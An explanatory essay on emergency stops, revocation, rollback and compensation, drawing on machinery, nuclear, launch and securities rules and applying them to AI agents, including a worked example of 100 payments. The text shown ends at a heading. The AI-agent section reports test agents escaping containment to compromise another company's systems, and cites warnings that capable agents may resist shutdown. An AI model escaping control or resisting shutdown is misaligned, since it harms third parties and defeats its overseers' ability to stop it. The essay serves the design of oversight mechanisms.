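# Emergency stop and rollback for automated systems that take consequential actions

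## What stopping, revoking and undoing each do

An emergency stop overrides a system's normal operation and halts it to prevent or limit harm. Rollback returns a system or its data to a recorded earlier state. Emergency stops are mostly associated with machinery and rollback with databases, but automated systems that pay invoices, alter records, drive vehicles or run industrial plants need both. A wrong entry in a draft is easy to undo, but a payment that has reached a stranger's account is harder to reverse, and an injury can't be undone.

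"Switching it off" can mean several different operations. Stopping a system controls what it does next and aims to bring it to a safe state, in which the system and whatever it acts on can remain without causing further harm. A lorry is in a safe state when parked, but not when halted on a level crossing. Revoking withdraws a permission or credential, so that other systems refuse later requests that rely on it, though the program that held it may keep running.

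Rollback and compensation deal with what has already happened. Rollback restores a record to its earlier state, so it works where the effect is itself a record. Where the effect cannot be erased, the remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one. The usual example is a refund, which leaves both the charge and the refund in the ledger, where rollback would leave neither. The customer has also gone without the money in the meantime.

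Which of these helps depends on timing. Every action has a commit point, after which the system that started it can no longer prevent its effect. A letter passes its commit point when it drops into the postbox, although nobody will read it until the next day. When someone orders a stop, some actions will usually have begun, been queued or been handed to another system, but their effects will not yet be final. These actions cause much of the difficulty of stopping software.

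### What the machinery standards require

The main standard for emergency stops on machines is ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), has been under periodic review since October 2025. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce hazards to people, the machine or work in progress. In a wider sense, the term also covers automatic trips, where a sensor or preset limit triggers the stop. Emergency stops for software need to include automatic trips because a program can send payments faster than a person can react.

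Under the standard, the stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, except that it may not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. A stop command stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and until then no start command can work on whatever has stopped.

A reset ends the stopped condition and permits a restart but does not cause one. IEC 60204-1, the companion standard for electrical equipment, has the same rule, which ABB, a maker of industrial controllers, quotes in a safety manual: the reset "shall not restart the machinery but only permit restarting". On a long conveyor with an emergency pull-wire along its side, a person resetting the wire at one end may not see a colleague's arm in the rollers at the other. The first edition of the stop standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery*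 (1996), therefore advises placing the reset where a person can see the whole wire or, if that isn't possible, inspecting the full length before resetting.

The 2015 edition of the ISO standard requires designers to consider the effects of an emergency stop beforehand, so that the person deciding whether to press it doesn't have to. This requirement is especially important for software. If money is leaving an account and the operator must work out which transfers a halt would leave incomplete, the system does not have an emergency stop in ISO's sense.

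The standard also classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. The European Commission's guide to European machinery law explains that the stop does not itself provide protection, because people use it only after a hazard has arisen despite the other measures. Machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk need not have one. The guide's example is a machine that could not stop any faster than it normally does without becoming unstable or breaking up.

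### Stop categories

How to bring a machine to rest is a separate design choice. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (IEC, 2016) sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. It is the sixth edition of IEC 60204-1, and IEC (2026) lists it, with a 2021 amendment, as current.

A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the actuators, the parts that produce motion, such as motors and cylinders. In Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, Pam Horbacovsky Klancewicz of the automation company Omron gives the example of pulling the plug and waiting. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest under control, then removes it. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on, as in an ordinary production pause. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a category 2 stop in which a robot arm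 stays on its path as it slows and its drives remain powered after it stops.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. Horbacovsky Klancewicz explains that category 2 is unsuitable because power remains available and the machine can restart without any further step. European law allows a stop with the power on for operational reasons, but only if the control system monitors that the machine stays still. The European Commission notes that a fault could otherwise set it moving.

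A category 0 stop is sometimes more dangerous than a controlled one. In the same Control Design piece, Zachary Stank of the component maker Phoenix Contact says a heavy flywheel or large spinning drum may stay in dangerous motion for a long time after its power is cut. Braking it under power and then cutting the supply stops it sooner. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* says a sudden loss of power can also throw a machine's internal mechanisms out of step and cause or worsen an injury. The American standard NFPA 79 nonetheless restricted emergency stops to category 0 until its 2002 revision.

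Even after a stop removes power from a machine's moving parts, other components may still need it to keep things from falling. ISO's example is the magnetic chuck, a clamp that holds a workpiece by magnetism. Cooling or dust extraction may also have to keep running. The safe state therefore depends on the machine, and switching everything off may not achieve it.

### Fail-safe design and the dead-man's switch

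If a stop depends on a signal getting through, the accident that makes it necessary may also cut the wire carrying the signal. A fail-safe machine instead runs only while a signal or supply is present, and stops when it is lost. ISO's 1996 edition applies this principle to pull-wires by requiring that a broken or loose wire trigger the stop command. It notes that this may be difficult in some places, such as open-cast mines, which may need another measure. The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies the same principle to interlocked guards, requiring that a missing or failed component stop the machine or prevent it from starting. According to Pilz (2023), a maker of safety equipment, the regulation's requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027.

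A dead-man's switch relies on a continuous signal from a person. The operator holds down a lever or pedal, and the machine stops when they let go. The Regulation contains two versions of this idea for mobile machinery. Controls that can cause dangerous movements must, with some exceptions, return to neutral as soon as the operator releases them. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The machine does not have to detect whether the operator has collapsed or the radio has failed, because it stops in either case. The drawback is that a poor radio link will also stop a machine that is working properly.

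Fail-safe design works only if the condition that follows the loss is itself safe. A crane that lifts with an electromagnet would drop its load if the current failed. The Regulation therefore also says that an interruption of power or of the network connection must not let a held piece fall, or prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command.

### From machines to software

A machine press causes harm at the machine itself, whereas a program's effects usually occur elsewhere, such as in a database or at a bank. By the time anyone intervenes, the program's instructions may be spread over several computers. There are therefore several places to intervene.

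The crudest way to stop an automated system is to have the operating system terminate the running program. This resembles a category 0 stop, in that it is immediate and leaves the program's work half done. A shutdown in which the program completes or abandons its current item, records how far it got and then exits is closer to category 1. A program that waits, still running and still holding its credentials, is in something like category 2, and as with a category 2 stop, a fault could start it again. The analogy is loose, but it distinguishes three things that a button marked "pause" might do.

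Operators can also pause a queue, where one program leaves instructions for another. The instructions stay there until somebody releases or deletes them. Or operators can put up a fence, which blocks further actions from a stopped system at the place where they would take effect.

Locks, which keep two programs from changing the same file at once, show why a fence is needed. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that acquires a lock, reads a file, changes it and writes it back. This is unsafe when the parts run on different computers, because each computer and the network between them can fail independently. *Distributed Lock Manager*, a textbook chapter from Third Bit, starts its solution with a lease, a lock that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. A lease works like a dead-man's switch, but its expiry changes only the lock service's records. If the holder freezes until the lease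 expires and then resumes, it will still write to the file as though it held the lock. Each new lock therefore comes with a fencing token, a number that increases every time a lock is granted, and the storage rejects any request with an old token. Hazelcast, whose software includes such a lock, refers readers to Kleppmann's post and to Google's paper on its lock service, Chubby.

The etcd project, which makes a data store that distributed systems use for coordination, supplies a runnable demonstration of revocation. One client takes a lock and pauses. The experimenter manually revokes its lease, and a second client takes the lock and writes successfully. When the first client resumes and tries to write, the storage rejects the write because the version the client presents is out of date. The revocation had worked, but only the check at the storage prevented the write, so the etcd notes assign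 that check to the shared resource.

This scheme needs an adjustment before it can be used for an emergency stop. The storage in the demonstration detects an old version by comparing it with a newer one, so protection begins only when a successor has written something. After an emergency stop there may be no successor. In that case, somebody has to configure the resource to reject everything from the stopped system.

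### One hundred payments

Suppose a software agent is paying 100 invoices when its owner discovers that the list of bank details is wrong. The agent writes each payment instruction into a queue. A separate program, the sender, takes instructions from the queue and submits them to the bank over a single connection, using the agent's credential. The bank checks the credential as each instruction arrives and does not accept cancellations. At the moment of the stop, 40 instructions have not been written, 30 are in the queue, 20 have gone to the bank but have not settled, and 10 have settled.

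Fifty payments are therefore under way, the 30 in the queue and the 20 at the bank. The commit point is the bank's acceptance, which leaves 70 payments that someone can still prevent and 30 that nobody can. Each measure, used alone, has these results:

| Measure | 40 not begun | 30 queued | 20 sent, unsettled | 10 settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | Never start | Still go out | Still settle | No effect |
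| Revoke the credential | Bank refuses them | Bank refuses them | Still settle | No effect |
| Fence the bank connection | Blocked | Blocked | Still settle | No effect |
| Compensate | Nothing to offset | Nothing to offset | Possible after settlement | Offset if recipients return the money |

Most people would try ending the process first, but it prevents the fewest payments of the three halting measures. Another 50 still settle, because 20 are already at the bank and the sender, a separate program, keeps sending the 30 in the queue. Even the 40 are safe only if nothing restarts the agent, and many servers run a supervisor that restarts any program that dies. Pausing the queue as well would hold the 30. European Union machinery law has a similar requirement for linked machines, whose stop controls must also halt related equipment, such as the sender here, if its continued operation may be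 dangerous.

Revoking the credential prevents 70 payments, but that number depends on when the bank checks the credential. If the bank checked it when each instruction entered the queue, the 30 payments already in the queue would still go through. The agent also keeps running and may try again with any other credential it holds.

The fence blocks the same 70 no matter which program sends them or which credential they carry, as long as there is no other route to the bank. If the bank accepted cancellations, the fence would have to let them through, much as a machine's emergency stop must not interfere with freeing a trapped person.

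For compensation, the owner can immediately ask the 10 recipients whose payments have settled to return the money, and can ask the other 20 once they have received theirs. Some may refuse, and asking doesn't stop any pending payments. Rollback would do harm here if the owner applied it carelessly. Restoring the agent's database to that morning's copy would not bring back any money, and it would erase the record that 30 instructions went to the bank, so a restarted agent could send them all again.

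The rule that a reset must not itself cause a restart applies here too. After the owner corrects the bank details and lifts the fence, the 30 queued instructions still contain the old details. If the sender resumes by itself, it will send all 30 payments with the wrong details.

People who build and regulate such systems disagree about which of these measures should do most of the protective work. Five positions recur:

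- A stop that is separate from the system, and in working order before the system first acts, should be able to halt it without its cooperation.
- Withdrawing permissions is enough, because a system whose requests everyone refuses can do no further harm.
- Systems should as far as possible take only actions that people can reverse, so that a late stop costs little.
- The system should detect its own faults and halt itself, since it has the earliest and fullest information about what it is doing.
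- Prevention should carry the load, because harm from a fast system will often be complete before any stop takes effect.

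## The case for a separate stop that works before the system acts

If an automated system starts doing harm and no stop is ready, the people responsible must find out what it can reach, decide where to block it, then build and test the block. The harm continues while they work, at the moment when they know least about the fault. If an agent pays an invoice every ten seconds and its owner needs an hour to work out how to close the bank connection, another 360 payments go out in that hour. With a stop already in place, payments continue only until the owner notices the problem and uses the stop. A working stop should therefore be a condition of starting the system.

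An improvised stop is also likely to be cruder than a planned one. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July. Anthropic disputed the need for the order, but whether or not it was needed, users it did not cover lost access because the company had no control that could block only foreign nationals.

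The argument for separation is that the fault that makes a stop necessary may also disable any stop the system controls. Suppose a program's "pause" button puts a message in the queue that the program reads. If the program has stopped reading its queue, it will never act on the message. Or suppose the stop is a separate program on the same server. It works 999 times in 1,000 when engineers test it while the server is quiet. But one in ten of the main program's serious faults is a runaway loop that leaves the server too busy to accept new commands. The stop will therefore fail in about one in ten real emergencies, and these tests won't detect the problem.

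In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the environment meant to contain them, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, Perez reports, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face's defence needed no cooperation from the agents or OpenAI. However, it protected only Hugging Face's own systems, and one incident is weak evidence of how often separate defences work.

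Regulators of nuclear power, space launches and securities trading have turned these arguments into rules. What they keep apart differs from field to field.

### Nuclear reactors

A nuclear power plant has a control system, which keeps the reactor at the power its operators want, and a protection system, which shuts it down when a measurement leaves the safe range. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* set minimum requirements for both in the United States. Criterion 24 requires the two systems to be separate enough that the failure of any single control component, or of any single component they share, leaves "intact a system satisfying all reliability, redundancy, and independence requirements".

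This wording permits some sharing but requires the designer to compensate for it. Suppose three pressure sensors feed the protection system, which shuts the reactor down when any two read too high, and the control system takes its reading from one of the three. If that sensor sticks at a normal value, the control system may let the pressure climb. Protection then depends on both of the other sensors, and a fault in either would leave the reactor running. Under Criterion 21, no single failure may remove the protection function, so this design does not comply. With a fourth sensor, three good ones remain after the shared one sticks, and two can still shut the reactor down if another fails. Alternatively, the designer can give the control system its own sensor.

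The neighbouring criteria require the protection system to start automatically and to keep the fuel within its limits through any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental withdrawal of the control rods that restrain the reaction. If the system loses power, becomes disconnected or is exposed to fire, water or extreme heat, it must fail into a safe state or one that the designer has shown to be acceptable. Designers must also use diverse components and operating principles as far as practical, and provide equipment outside the control room that can shut the reactor down promptly.

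The Code of Federal Regulations counts several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure, so a designer cannot excuse the loss of two cables in the same fire by treating it as two separate failures. Even so, the introduction to the criteria lists systematic, concurrent failures of redundant parts among the matters still to be worked out, and common-cause failure remains the main difficulty for separated stops.

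An application for a construction permit must include the plant's principal design criteria, so the question of what the protection system shares with the control system comes up before the plant is built.

### Space launches

The only way to make a rocket safe when it veers towards a town is to end its flight where the debris will do little harm. The Code of Federal Regulations defines this flight abort as a "controlled ending to vehicle flight" that limits the hazard to the public and property. It is carried out with a flight safety system, which consists of a tracking system and a flight termination system that typically cuts the engines or breaks up the vehicle.

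Since March 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done all its commercial launch licensing under one set of rules, Part 450, which replaced four older ones, according to the FAA (2026). Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator must protect people in uncontrolled areas from a high-consequence event in every phase of flight. Flight abort is one of three ways to do this, so Part 450 does not require every rocket to carry a flight safety system. The operator can instead show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would have consequences above a set limit, or that the vehicle has demonstrated enough reliability to satisfy the FAA.

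Where an operator relies on flight abort and the possible consequences are severe, the system must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. This means the evidence must support, at that confidence level, a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000. Part 450 kept this figure from the older rules. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applied it to both the termination system and the command system on the ground, and required an analysis of single points of failure. The command system's period of reliable operation began when preflight testing and verification were complete, so the system had to be working before the flight started.

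The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft on systems that need less reliability than this, describes the practical steps. An applicant first submits an analysis of how a failure could affect the public and a preliminary estimate of the system's reliability. Engineers then test sample units under conditions harsher than they expect in flight and do not fly those units afterwards. They check every unit that will fly for defects and run confidence tests on the entire system before flight. Part 450's flight commit criteria also require the operator to confirm that safety-critical systems are ready before starting a flight.

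A reliable flight termination system must end the flight when necessary and must not destroy a rocket that is flying normally. The FAA also requires the system to survive any conditions in which it might have to act. If it could not, the safety analysis must treat its reliability as zero, however well it performed in bench tests. The same reasoning supports a separate stop. An exception is usually possible for liquid-fuelled rockets, because conditions that destroy the termination system usually break up the rocket too.

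### Securities trading

Orders to buy and sell securities reach an exchange through brokers. Many brokers let customers' trading programs send orders directly to the exchange under the broker's identity. Before 2010, some did so without checking the orders first. That year the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which requires automatic checks before an order enters the market. The checks must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders whose price or size suggests an error, and apparent duplicates.

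The rule places these checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception that lets another registered broker perform some of them. A customer whose program is misbehaving therefore cannot raise the limit or bypass it. Because the separation is one of authority, the check may run on ordinary servers as long as the customer cannot change it, whereas a reactor's protection system has separate sensors and wiring. The rule gives less protection when the broker's own program runs out of control, as Knight Capital's did in 2012, because the same firm then runs both the program and the check.

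Article 12 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality". A firm must be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders" on any or all of the venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the others.

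An order waiting at an exchange is an action under way, and its commit point is the moment when somebody trades against it. Unlike the bank in the example of 100 payments, an exchange accepts cancellations, so the kill function can cancel waiting orders, but it can't undo completed trades. Cancelling orders also doesn't stop the program that sent them, which could submit replacements within milliseconds unless something blocks new orders too. A firm therefore needs both the European power to cancel and an American-style check at the point of entry. The European regulation also includes pre-trade checks, and it requires firms to set limits on an algorithm's orders, positions and venues before deploying it.

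### AI agents

AI agents are programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) propose ten principles for managing them in a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities from an international meeting in May 2026. The eighth principle, interruptibility, is that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

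Some guidance calls for shutdown mechanisms that "operate outside the agent's reasoning loop". In that loop, the model reads the result of its last action, chooses the next one and repeats. If someone types an instruction to stop, it enters the loop as more text, which the model may misread or lose track of in a long record. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals. A command that ends the process or closes a fence takes effect without going through the model. In its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly advises running kill switches in a separate layer that the agent cannot alter. Huawei's policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process.

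The principle also includes graduated intervention, which means operators should be able to slow, pause, isolate or terminate an agent, and to redirect it without abandoning the whole task. IBM's AGENTSAFE, a framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, first limits how often an agent may use its tools, then cuts off sensitive resources, and in critical cases activates a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover.

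Asking an operator to choose between four responses is hard to reconcile with ISO's rule that the person at the button should not have to weigh the effects of stopping, because the operator must deliberate while harm accumulates. The Singapore principle partly addresses this by having deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use, set thresholds for intervention in proportion to the severity of the anomaly. Operators would still need one control that triggers a full stop directly.

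Under the principle, whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must both halt the agent and revert its effects when necessary. That may be the deployer, the company that provides the computing platform, or both. Reverting works well for files and databases inside that environment. In the payments example, however, the money is at a bank and then with the recipients, and neither the deployer nor the platform provider controls those accounts. Somebody would have to agree with the bank beforehand on how to hold or recall a payment.

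Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each point where someone could halt it.

The proposal rests partly on a study of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded independently. Roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained had no stop. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, cases involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop, while cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional means. The finding about agents supports the timing argument, since the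 capacity was lacking when people needed it. The 80 percent figure will make stops look rarer than they are, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out systems that somebody stopped before they did any harm.

### Delay and cost

Requiring a working stop before a system can act takes time and money, and the delay can itself cause harm. If a new reactor opens two years late because its designers had to prove that its protection system was independent of its control system, a coal plant may run for two more years in its place. The same applies to any automated system that would be safer than what it replaces.

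The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has itself taken up a version of this objection. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let applicants depart from the general design criteria, including Criterion 24, without an exemption. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Nieh aims for the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

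The NRC estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry a net $1.86 billion, or about $802 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year. Those totals cover 17 measures, including changes to siting, emergency planning and the start of construction, so they don't show how much it costs to separate protection from control. The space industry's complaints are partly about procedure. The FAA's *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report* recommends simpler and clearer procedures for using existing technical standards to show that a flight safety system is highly reliable, which an operator could support while still wanting the system.

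Much of the expense comes from proving that the stop works. To show by trials alone, at 95 percent confidence, that a stop works at least 999 times in 1,000, engineers would need 2,995 successful trials in a row. To show that it works at least 9 times in 10, they would need 29. Nobody test-fires 2,995 termination systems, so regulators rely on design analysis and component tests, but the difference between the two numbers gives some idea of how much more expensive each increase in assurance is. The objection is therefore a good argument against requiring the highest grade of stop for everything.

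This objection is weaker against having a stop at all, particularly in software, where the effort depends heavily on when the stop is added. Leaving it until later may save some weeks before launch, but it makes the work harder. An engineer who is still designing a payment agent can send all its payments through one connection and put the stop there. If the engineer waits a year, they must first find every route to the bank that the agent has acquired in the meantime.

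### Systems with little at stake

A program that sorts photographs into folders does not need as much protection as a rocket, and regulators also accept less protection for lower-risk systems in their own fields. For example, the NRC says that most small nuclear facilities that do not generate power, such as research reactors, can pose an acceptably small or insignificant risk to the public without any separation between the reactor's protection system and its other subsystems. The protection system and the other subsystems can share a control console.

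These facilities still have protection. The same guidance describes instruments that scram the reactor, or shut it down rapidly. A system with low stakes still needs a way to be stopped, but the stop can be less separate from the system. For the photograph program, the operating system's ordinary command for ending a process would probably be enough, even though it shares a computer, a power supply and most of its software with the program.

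An operator also has to show that the stakes are low. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation* exempts a safety-critical system in a launch vehicle only if the operator demonstrates through a hazard analysis that a condition that could kill or seriously injure members of the public is extremely remote. A developer's impression that a program is harmless would not meet that standard.

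The demonstration is harder to rely on for long when the system is software. A rocket's mass and fuel limit the damage it can do, and both are known before launch. The damage a program can do depends on what it can access, which someone can change in an afternoon. An agent that drafts invoices can do little damage until its owner lets it pay them. Small actions also add up, since a thousand mistaken payments of £50 come to £50,000. This is one reason the SEC rule limits a customer's total exposure as well as individual orders.

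### Matching the stop to the possible harm

The launch rules contain the most explicit scale for deciding how good a stop has to be. It uses conditional expected casualties, the average number of people whom a failure would be expected to kill or seriously injure if that failure occurred. The FAA applies it to reasonably foreseeable failures in any significant period of flight:

| Expected casualties if the failure occurs | Flight safety system required | Design reliability |
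|---|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | Highly reliable | 0.999 |
| More than 0.001, up to 0.01 | Reduced reliability | 0.900 |
| 0.001 or less | None | Not applicable |

The scale is conditional, meaning that it measures how bad a failure would be and leaves out how likely it is. An operator therefore cannot reach the bottom row by arguing that the rocket will probably fly straight. Demonstrated reliability can count, but only through a separate route that the FAA must approve. That route looks hard to use for AI agents, because a record of safe operation applies only to a particular version, and developers often replace the underlying model within months.

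The nuclear criteria contain the same idea in general terms. Criterion 21 in the Code of Federal Regulations requires reliability and testability "commensurate with the safety functions to be performed". Together, the sources support a rule that the worst harm a foreseeable fault could do before anyone intervened should determine how separate and how reliable the stop must be. Under this rule, the operator should also have to justify its estimate of that harm before the system starts.

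Under this rule, a software agent whose bank limits its spending to £200 a day could run with an ordinary stop on the agent's own server. An agent that can empty a payroll account would need a stop that it cannot alter, on equipment that keeps working if the agent's server fails. Its owner would need evidence that this stop works before the agent makes its first payment. If the owner of the first agent later wanted a higher spending limit, the stronger stop would have to be in place before the bank raised it.

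## The case for withdrawing permissions, and what it leaves running

An agent can empty a payroll account only if the bank accepts its credential. The bank checks the credential on its own computers, which the agent cannot alter and which keep working if the agent's server fails. The company that owns the agent may therefore already have most of a separate emergency stop. If it withdraws the credential, the bank will refuse the next payment whether or not the agent cooperates.

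Withdrawing permissions works on software because a program can rarely do much outside its own computer by itself. To move money or delete a record at another company, it has to send a request, and the service that receives the request checks who is asking and what they may do. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, which cannot all be shut off at one point. But each of those computers still needs credentials that other services accept.

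Withdrawing permissions can also be precise. If forty agents run on one server and one goes wrong, switching off the server stops all forty, while withdrawing that agent's credential leaves the other thirty-nine running. Companies already know how to do this because they withdraw access whenever an employee leaves. They have the staff and software in place, and regular use is likely to expose faults in the procedure, whereas faults in an emergency stop that nobody has pressed for three years could go unnoticed.

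Some vendors now sell tools for withdrawing an agent's permissions as kill switches. Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce business MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but Axios reports no test of that claim.

Withdrawing permissions can stop only actions that depend on a permission check. A controller that opens a valve through a cable presents no credential to the valve, so there is nothing to withdraw. For software that works through banks, cloud services and other companies' systems, whether withdrawal works depends on when those systems check the permission.

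### How services withdraw access

A program usually signs in through an identity provider, a service that confirms the identity of people and programs to other services. The provider issues an access token, a signed digital pass, and a refresh token, which the program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. When the program presents its access token to a mail server, for example, the server can check the signature and expiry date without contacting the identity provider. This makes each request faster, but the server may keep accepting the token after the program's permissions have been withdrawn.

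Access tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, last one hour by default, according to *Continuous access evaluation* in Microsoft's documentation. Revoking a program's refresh token prevents it from getting another access token but doesn't affect the one it already holds. In an example from Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), an administrator who suspects an attack disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, but the attacker's access token keeps working for up to 90 minutes.

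Short-lived credentials reduce the gap. A token that lasts five minutes works like a dead-man's switch, since access ends unless the provider renews it. It has a similar drawback, because if the identity provider is unavailable for ten minutes, every program with a five-minute token loses access, including those that are working properly. Microsoft experimented with shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risks.

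Another method leaves the token alone and changes what it permits. On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, nobody can revoke temporary credentials before they expire, but the platform checks their permissions at each request, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can therefore restrict them by adding an explicit deny rule, which overrides any rule that allows an action.

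AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how to withdraw permissions from active sessions of a role, which is a set of permissions that people and programs take on for a limited time. When an administrator revokes the active sessions, AWS attaches a rule that denies every action to any session that began before a cut-off time. The cut-off is set about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that begin while the rule is still taking effect across the system. Sessions that begin after the cut-off are unaffected.

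This rule works well against a stolen credential, because the thief has only the old session and legitimate users can sign in again. It works much less well against a runaway agent. An agent that is still entitled to the role can request a new session and resume after half a minute, so the administrator has to remove that entitlement too. The rule also misses requests signed with a user's long-term credentials, which have no issue time to compare with the cut-off.

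AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends that administrators create a deny policy for an unspecified user in advance and fill in the name when they need to revoke someone's access. Revocation should be ready before a system starts for the same reason that a stop should be.

Continuous access evaluation tries to keep the quick local check while letting the service hear about withdrawals. Microsoft describes the sequence:

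1. A program obtains an access token from Entra.
2. An administrator revokes the user's sessions, and Entra sends a revocation event to services that subscribe to such events, such as Exchange Online.
3. The program presents its token, which has not expired.
4. The service checks both the token and the revocation events it has received, refuses the request and tells the program to obtain a new token.
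5. The program returns to Entra, which reassesses the user and asks them to sign in again.

Because services no longer have to wait for expiry, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". A service that missed the revocation event could accept the token for up to 27 hours longer than it would accept one with the default lifetime. The mechanism also doesn't support guest accounts or some combinations of program and service. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, announced support for it in Azure DevOps, the company's platform for software developers. Access there could previously last for up to an hour after an administrator disabled an account.

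### How long withdrawal takes

The providers' figures vary widely, even within one company's products. The last column of this table shows how many actions an agent could take during the delay if it acted every ten seconds, like the invoice-paying agent in the previous section.

| Change | Reported delay | Actions during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Entra: disabled account, ordinary access token | Up to 60–90 minutes | 360–540 |
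| Entra: revocation through continuous access evaluation | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Up to 90 |
| Entra: change to a group or access policy | Up to one day | Up to 8,640 |
| Google Cloud: change to an allow or deny policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | 12–42 or more |
| Google Cloud: change to a group | Several minutes, possibly hours | 360 for each hour |
| AWS: revocation of a role's sessions | Allowance of about 30 seconds | About 3 |

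The AWS figure is the time allowance built into the deny rule, and AWS does not promise that every change will spread within it. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes are not always visible immediately, because the service runs on computers in data centres around the world. Google's policy figures come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*.

Changes to group membership take effect slowly at both Microsoft and Google. Many organisations manage access by putting people and programs into groups, so an administrator in a hurry may remove the agent from its group and assume that its access has ended at once. According to Google Cloud, removing a member is generally slower to take effect than adding one. For urgent cases, Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions as well.

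How much a delay in revoking permissions matters depends on the harm the agent can do before the revocation takes effect. An agent that can spend £200 a minute could spend £400 during a two-minute delay and £12,000 during an hour. The owner can calculate both losses before the agent starts, and may find only the smaller one acceptable. Revocation can therefore serve as the emergency stop for many ordinary agents, if the owner has chosen the method beforehand and measured how long it takes.

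### What revocation does in law

Suppose a company withdraws its purchasing agent's authority at noon, and five minutes later the agent orders £10,000 of steel from a supplier that doesn't know about the change. Under common law, the withdrawal ends the agent's actual authority. But a company that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice that its authority has ended, so the supplier can probably hold the company to the order.

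*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture to close this gap. A registry would tie each AI agent to an identified person or company, and the agent's credentials would derive from its registration. Each business that deals with agents would run a program, called a legal interlock, that checks the agent's credentials before every act. Machine-readable contracts would set the conditions for revocation, such as a breach, an instruction from the owner or an unauthorised copy of the agent.

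When one of those conditions occurs, the system invalidates every credential derived from the agent's registration, including those of its sub-agents, and notifies the interlocks of the businesses the agent deals with. A business that doesn't receive the notice can keep accepting a revoked credential only until its validity period ends. The revocation document also settles the legal status of the agent's actions before and after revocation. The contract can make the notice binding from the moment the system records it, and can specify who bears any losses between then and when a business stops accepting the credential.

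In this architecture, Blycha and colleagues would timestamp the end of authority and the end of activity separately, so that the parties can measure the time between them. In the steel example, the record might show that authority ended at 12:00, the order arrived at 12:05 and the supplier's interlock received the notice at 12:06. A court could then apply whatever the contract provides for orders placed in those six minutes.

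This would settle many disputes about who pays. It would help less with stopping the agent quickly, since the notice still has to reach each business, and businesses outside the scheme have no interlock to receive it. Whether an entry in the registry counts as notice to outsiders would depend on legislation. The contracts may also require a period of notice, or a chance to remedy a breach, before revocation takes effect, which is fair to a business partner but unsuitable in an emergency. As an intermediate step, the proposal lets the owner narrow what the agent may do without ending its authority altogether. The proposal lists empirical validation among the questions still open.

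### Checking permission at every action

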